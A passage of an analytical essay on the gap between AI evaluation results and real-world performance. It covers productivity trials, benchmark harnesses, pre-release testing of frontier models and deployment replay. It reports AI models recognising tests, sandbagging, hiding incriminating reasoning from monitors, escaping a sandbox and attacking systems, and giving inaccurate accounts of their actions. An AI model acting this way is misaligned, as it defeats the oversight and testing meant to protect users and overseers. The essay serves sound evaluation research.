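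Suppose a programmer's tasks are equally long, and AI cuts the time they take by 10% for half of them and 60% for the other half, an average saving of 35%. If she submits all of the first kind but only half of the second, the trial will measure a saving of about 27%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20% speed-up using assumptions chosen to favour AI.

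Citing the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools would therefore be a mistake. Demirer and colleagues also found that each generation of tools had a larger effect. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%, and adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to about 140%. But neither study shows how much time current tools save on mature projects.

The results from medicine and biology also come from older models. The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and most of the biology trial took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the biology result as an estimate of the worst that newer models could do. Better models would probably help with the incorrect DNA sequences, but it is less certain that they would help novices who don't know what to ask.

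Users also change over time. During the eight weeks in the laboratory, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Over longer periods, people may get better at using AI or lose skills they no longer practise, and a test that lasts an afternoon cannot detect either change.

### A review of 28 failures

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes the much broader claim that 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software and law show a "systematic" gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness. The individual studies above make such a gap believable, but the review is poor evidence of how common it is.

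Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they searched for cases or decided which to include, and they list only cases they regard as failures. They give the number of cases as 28 in the abstract, 25 later in the text and 24 in the heading of the table that lists them.

Many of the cases are not about generative AI, the review's subject. They include a score for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, a tenant-screening system and false alarms from heart monitors. Other cases do not come from deployments. One combines older research on memory with the suggestion that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken learning. Another is the finding that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's code contained security weaknesses. That finding came from a controlled test, in which researchers used programming exercises designed to test for such weaknesses, so it cannot show that controlled tests fail to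 predict performance in use.

The review's best-known medical case is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mondal and Bhardwaj write that it missed 67% of cases and gave false alerts for 18% of patients. In the original study, however, the 18% was the share of hospital stays with any alert, correct or false. The review's table also contradicts its text by describing the outside evaluation as finding "high or reasonable" performance. The software performed poorly in that evaluation, but it is a predictive model, not a generative one.

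Even 28 well-documented failures would not show that benchmarks are bad predictors. The list leaves out successes, as with the famous weapon programmes, and it also leaves out systems with low scores. Suppose researchers follow 70 AI systems with high benchmark scores and 70 with low ones, and 42 of the high scorers and 7 of the low scorers prove useful. The other 28 high scorers would make a list as long as the review's, but the benchmark would still be a good guide, because 60% of high scorers would be useful, compared with 10% of low scorers.

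The list may also leave out failures. Choong and colleagues say that practitioners often describe the most striking disappointments at workshops but never publish them.

Mondal and Bhardwaj's recommendations are better than their evidence. They want evaluators to compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They also want evaluators to report results separately for different groups of users and to check later whether people can still do the work unaided. The Oxford trial made that three-way comparison. Without a group working alone, the researchers would have known that users did worse than the models, but not that the models had failed to help them.

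## Pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI models

The Oxford trial tested models that the public could already use. A developer must decide whether to release a new model before anyone can run such a trial. Mistakes are also becoming more dangerous, because the newest models can operate computers by themselves and break into them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model on 3 September, shows what a leading developer now tests before a release.

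### From capability tests to the release decision

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Many are ordinary benchmarks, but some test for dangerous skills. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That put it at the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and OpenAI still released it, but with stronger protections.

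Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. In one, OpenAI gave Astra tasks in workplace software such as email and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added the written policy that tells its deployed models when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy more than halved the older model's rate, so a test without it is a poor guide to how often users of that model would have had trouble.

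Developers also bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's card covers evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research. Many outside experts do red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a red team, unlike a fixed benchmark, can adapt its attacks to the model it is testing. But its findings depend on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. A short exercise with restricted access may miss serious faults.

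Finally, the developer compares the results with its thresholds and decides whether to release the model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such measures are voluntary, and there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before the model is released.

| Step | Closest military equivalent | What an operational test would add |
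|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developmental test | Typical users and their real mix of tasks |
| Behavioural tests | Developmental test, sometimes in a realistic setting | The finished product, with its safeguards |
| Red-teaming and outside evaluations | Developmental test with a realistic opponent | Testers with the power to insist on enough time and access |
| Use by the developer's staff | Early field trial with expert users | Customers who did not build the model |
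| Decision against thresholds | Production decision | An independent report on whether the tests were adequate |

Most of this is developmental testing, even when the tasks look realistic. OpenAI ran many of its tests without the filters and monitors that protect the public product. This is a sound way to find the model's weaknesses, but it tests a component rather than the system people will use. OpenAI's staff also used Astra for coding before the release, at first under restrictions. They did real work with it, which no benchmark can offer, but they are a kind of golden crew. The Oxford trial showed that a developer can go badly wrong by leaving out ordinary users.

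### Two scores for one model

A capability test also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model a task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Its score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores for the same model in two harnesses:

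| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning turned off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. The best run in the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

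Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The adapter score is a better predictor of how Astra will perform in OpenAI's products, because the products also retain reasoning and condense long conversations.

OpenAI had made this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With the two product settings turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same kind of effect.

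Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it did this too. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about office work, because ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

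### Errors in both directions

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They give three main reasons for the gap.

Many benchmarks fail to measure the intended skill, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Models can also score well and still behave badly in use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also cannot foresee everything users will try. Some models that had learned to refuse a harmful request would answer it when the user rephrased it in the past tense.

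Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that once models can answer most of the questions, only the few hardest ones still separate better models from worse ones. If questions have leaked into the training data, the score partly measures memorization.

These faults mostly make a model look more useful than it is. A weak test can also fail to draw out what a model can do, making it look less capable than it is. This is called under-elicitation, and it matters most when the capability is dangerous. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a skill useful to criminals, and a developer had decided to add safeguards at 80%. Astra would score well below 80% in the standard harness, but a criminal with a better harness would have a model that scored 99.9%.

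Testing with too few attempts can have the same effect as testing with weak tools. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for OpenAI and others, measured how often hidden instructions in a web page or document could make Astra do something harmful. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since some scenarios resist attack much better than others. But an estimate based on 15 attempts clearly does not measure the risk from an attacker who can make a thousand.

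To estimate how useful a model will be, testers should give it the tools and instructions that ordinary customers will have. To find out whether it is dangerous, they should give it the best tools a determined attacker could obtain, and enough attempts. The estimate of danger goes out of date after release, because people keep building better tools for the same model.

### When a model recognises a test

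A model that recognises a test may act differently, just as an operator who knows a vehicle is coming searches differently. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. In experiments, some models have also deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a model does something unauthorised in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true one, and more tests of the same kind would not correct this. The error could also go the other way, since a model that thinks a situation is a harmless exercise might attack a target that it would leave alone in a real task.

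This is difficult to measure. OpenAI counts the cases in which a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, considers how someone will grade or monitor it. In a 9 September revision of the system card, OpenAI stressed that this measures only what the model writes down. If the count falls from one model to the next, the newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention it less.

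That second possibility deserves attention with Astra, which OpenAI found was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra also managed to underperform without detection when testers instructed it to. Because the testers asked for this behaviour, the experiments show that Astra is capable of it, but not that it tends to do it unprompted. The findings still weaken any assurance based on reading the model's reasoning and finding nothing wrong.

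### Replaying real traffic

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of conversations that people had with an earlier model and remove information that could identify the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind serves as a forecast of how often it will occur once the new model is in service. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecasts.

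They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In replay, the new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty.

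The researchers used replay to forecast rates for GPT-5.4 and fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the forecasts were no better than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were usually closer than that assumption where the rate had changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The worst miss was for a kind of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

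Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce the real technical environment, especially the tools the model could use. With a perfect copy of that environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy. The developmental test of the stationary vehicle on base power also failed to reproduce the real technical environment.

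Replay has limits that better engineering will not remove. The user cannot react to the new reply, so faults that build up over a long exchange may not appear. The sample reflects what people asked the old model to do, and they may ask a more capable model for different things. The study also left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. Some harms are too rare to find this way. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing that a harm occurs less than once in ten million conversations would take about 30 million conversations without a case. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents replay as a supplement to targeted tests and red-teaming.

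OpenAI used a similar method for Astra, replaying more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming tool. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. But the graders identified misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, and Astra is less likely to write incriminating things there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a change in what Astra writes rather than what it does. Hiding the reasoning from the graders and having them grade only the actions would help to distinguish these two changes. OpenAI also cautions that work inside the company differs from customers' work.

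### The July 2026 incidents

A model's actions during a test can affect systems outside it, although evaluators normally assume they won't. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI, the most difficult problems were central to the incident.

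The incident most obviously harmed Hugging Face, but it also made the measurements less reliable. If a model can reach the internet, a high score may reflect outside help, and testers who believe their network is closed will credit the model with skills it did not use. Agents on separate tasks had also communicated with one another, so their runs were not independent trials. The testers could not have used their records to correct the score later, because those records described conditions that did not exist.

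OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. But on 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions through a weakness in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A repaired test environment is itself a revised system, and closing the known escape route did not show that there were no others.

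The incident showed how models behave when they face a very hard problem and can reach something they should leave alone. OpenAI built a new test around this, taking the hardest ExploitGym problems and planting a second flag, or honeypot, in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should not attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% without specifying the effort.) Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

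OpenAI had penalised Astra for cheating in other tasks but had not trained it on honeypots of this kind, so the result is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. But the test has only two planted targets, and OpenAI chose the situation because an earlier model had failed in it. Mint also reports that, in a simulation, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Astra may respect a boundary in only some settings, so a zero in one test does not show that it behaves well in general.

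### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the revised version it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. In some tests, it continued without asking permission or gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

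Jain said that the revised model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. A model that persists will finish more tasks, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask. A developer who measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. OpenAI found the problem because it also tested for behaviour that the revision could make worse, as a regression test should.

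Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch, a rare decision for a major developer, and that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, even of an important product, but much weaker evidence that they will stop every release they should. Because OpenAI did not name the evaluations, outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was or whether the same standard would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI also set the standard for its own tests and could have set a lower one.

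OpenAI released another revision, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it again reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It was also the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of new AI). OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. To show that GPT-6.2 fixed GPT-6.1's faults, OpenAI would need to compare the two models on the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 did badly and on new ones that nobody had used to guide the repair.

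### Using tests to rule a model out

Pre-deployment tests are arguably still useful for ruling systems out despite the evaluation gap, because developers usually learn more from a failure than from a pass. A model that deceives its users in a test is capable of deceiving them, however artificial the test was. But a model may pass only because the test did not include a situation in which it would behave badly.

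Suppose one candidate model in five has a serious fault, and the tests detect 60% of faulty models and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones. Then 75% of the models that fail have the fault, compared with just under 10% of those that pass. Now suppose models recognise many of the tests, so that the tests detect only 20% of faulty ones. A failure still raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 50%, which is ample reason to investigate, but a pass lowers it only to about 17% and so tells the developer almost nothing about whether the model is sound.

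Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than finding grounds to reject it. To show that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer has to test it with good tools, skilled prompting and many attempts, and find that it still falls well short. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help of this kind. The companies did so even though the tests had not established that the models were dangerous.

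A failed test can also mislead. OpenAI selected many of its scenarios because they were likely to provoke bad behaviour, so models fail in them far more often than in ordinary use. A developer who rejected every model that failed one scenario would never release anything. But retesting until a model passes risks releasing one that should have been rejected, as with weapons. A pass would be stronger evidence if outside evaluators held back some of their tests for the version the company intends to release.
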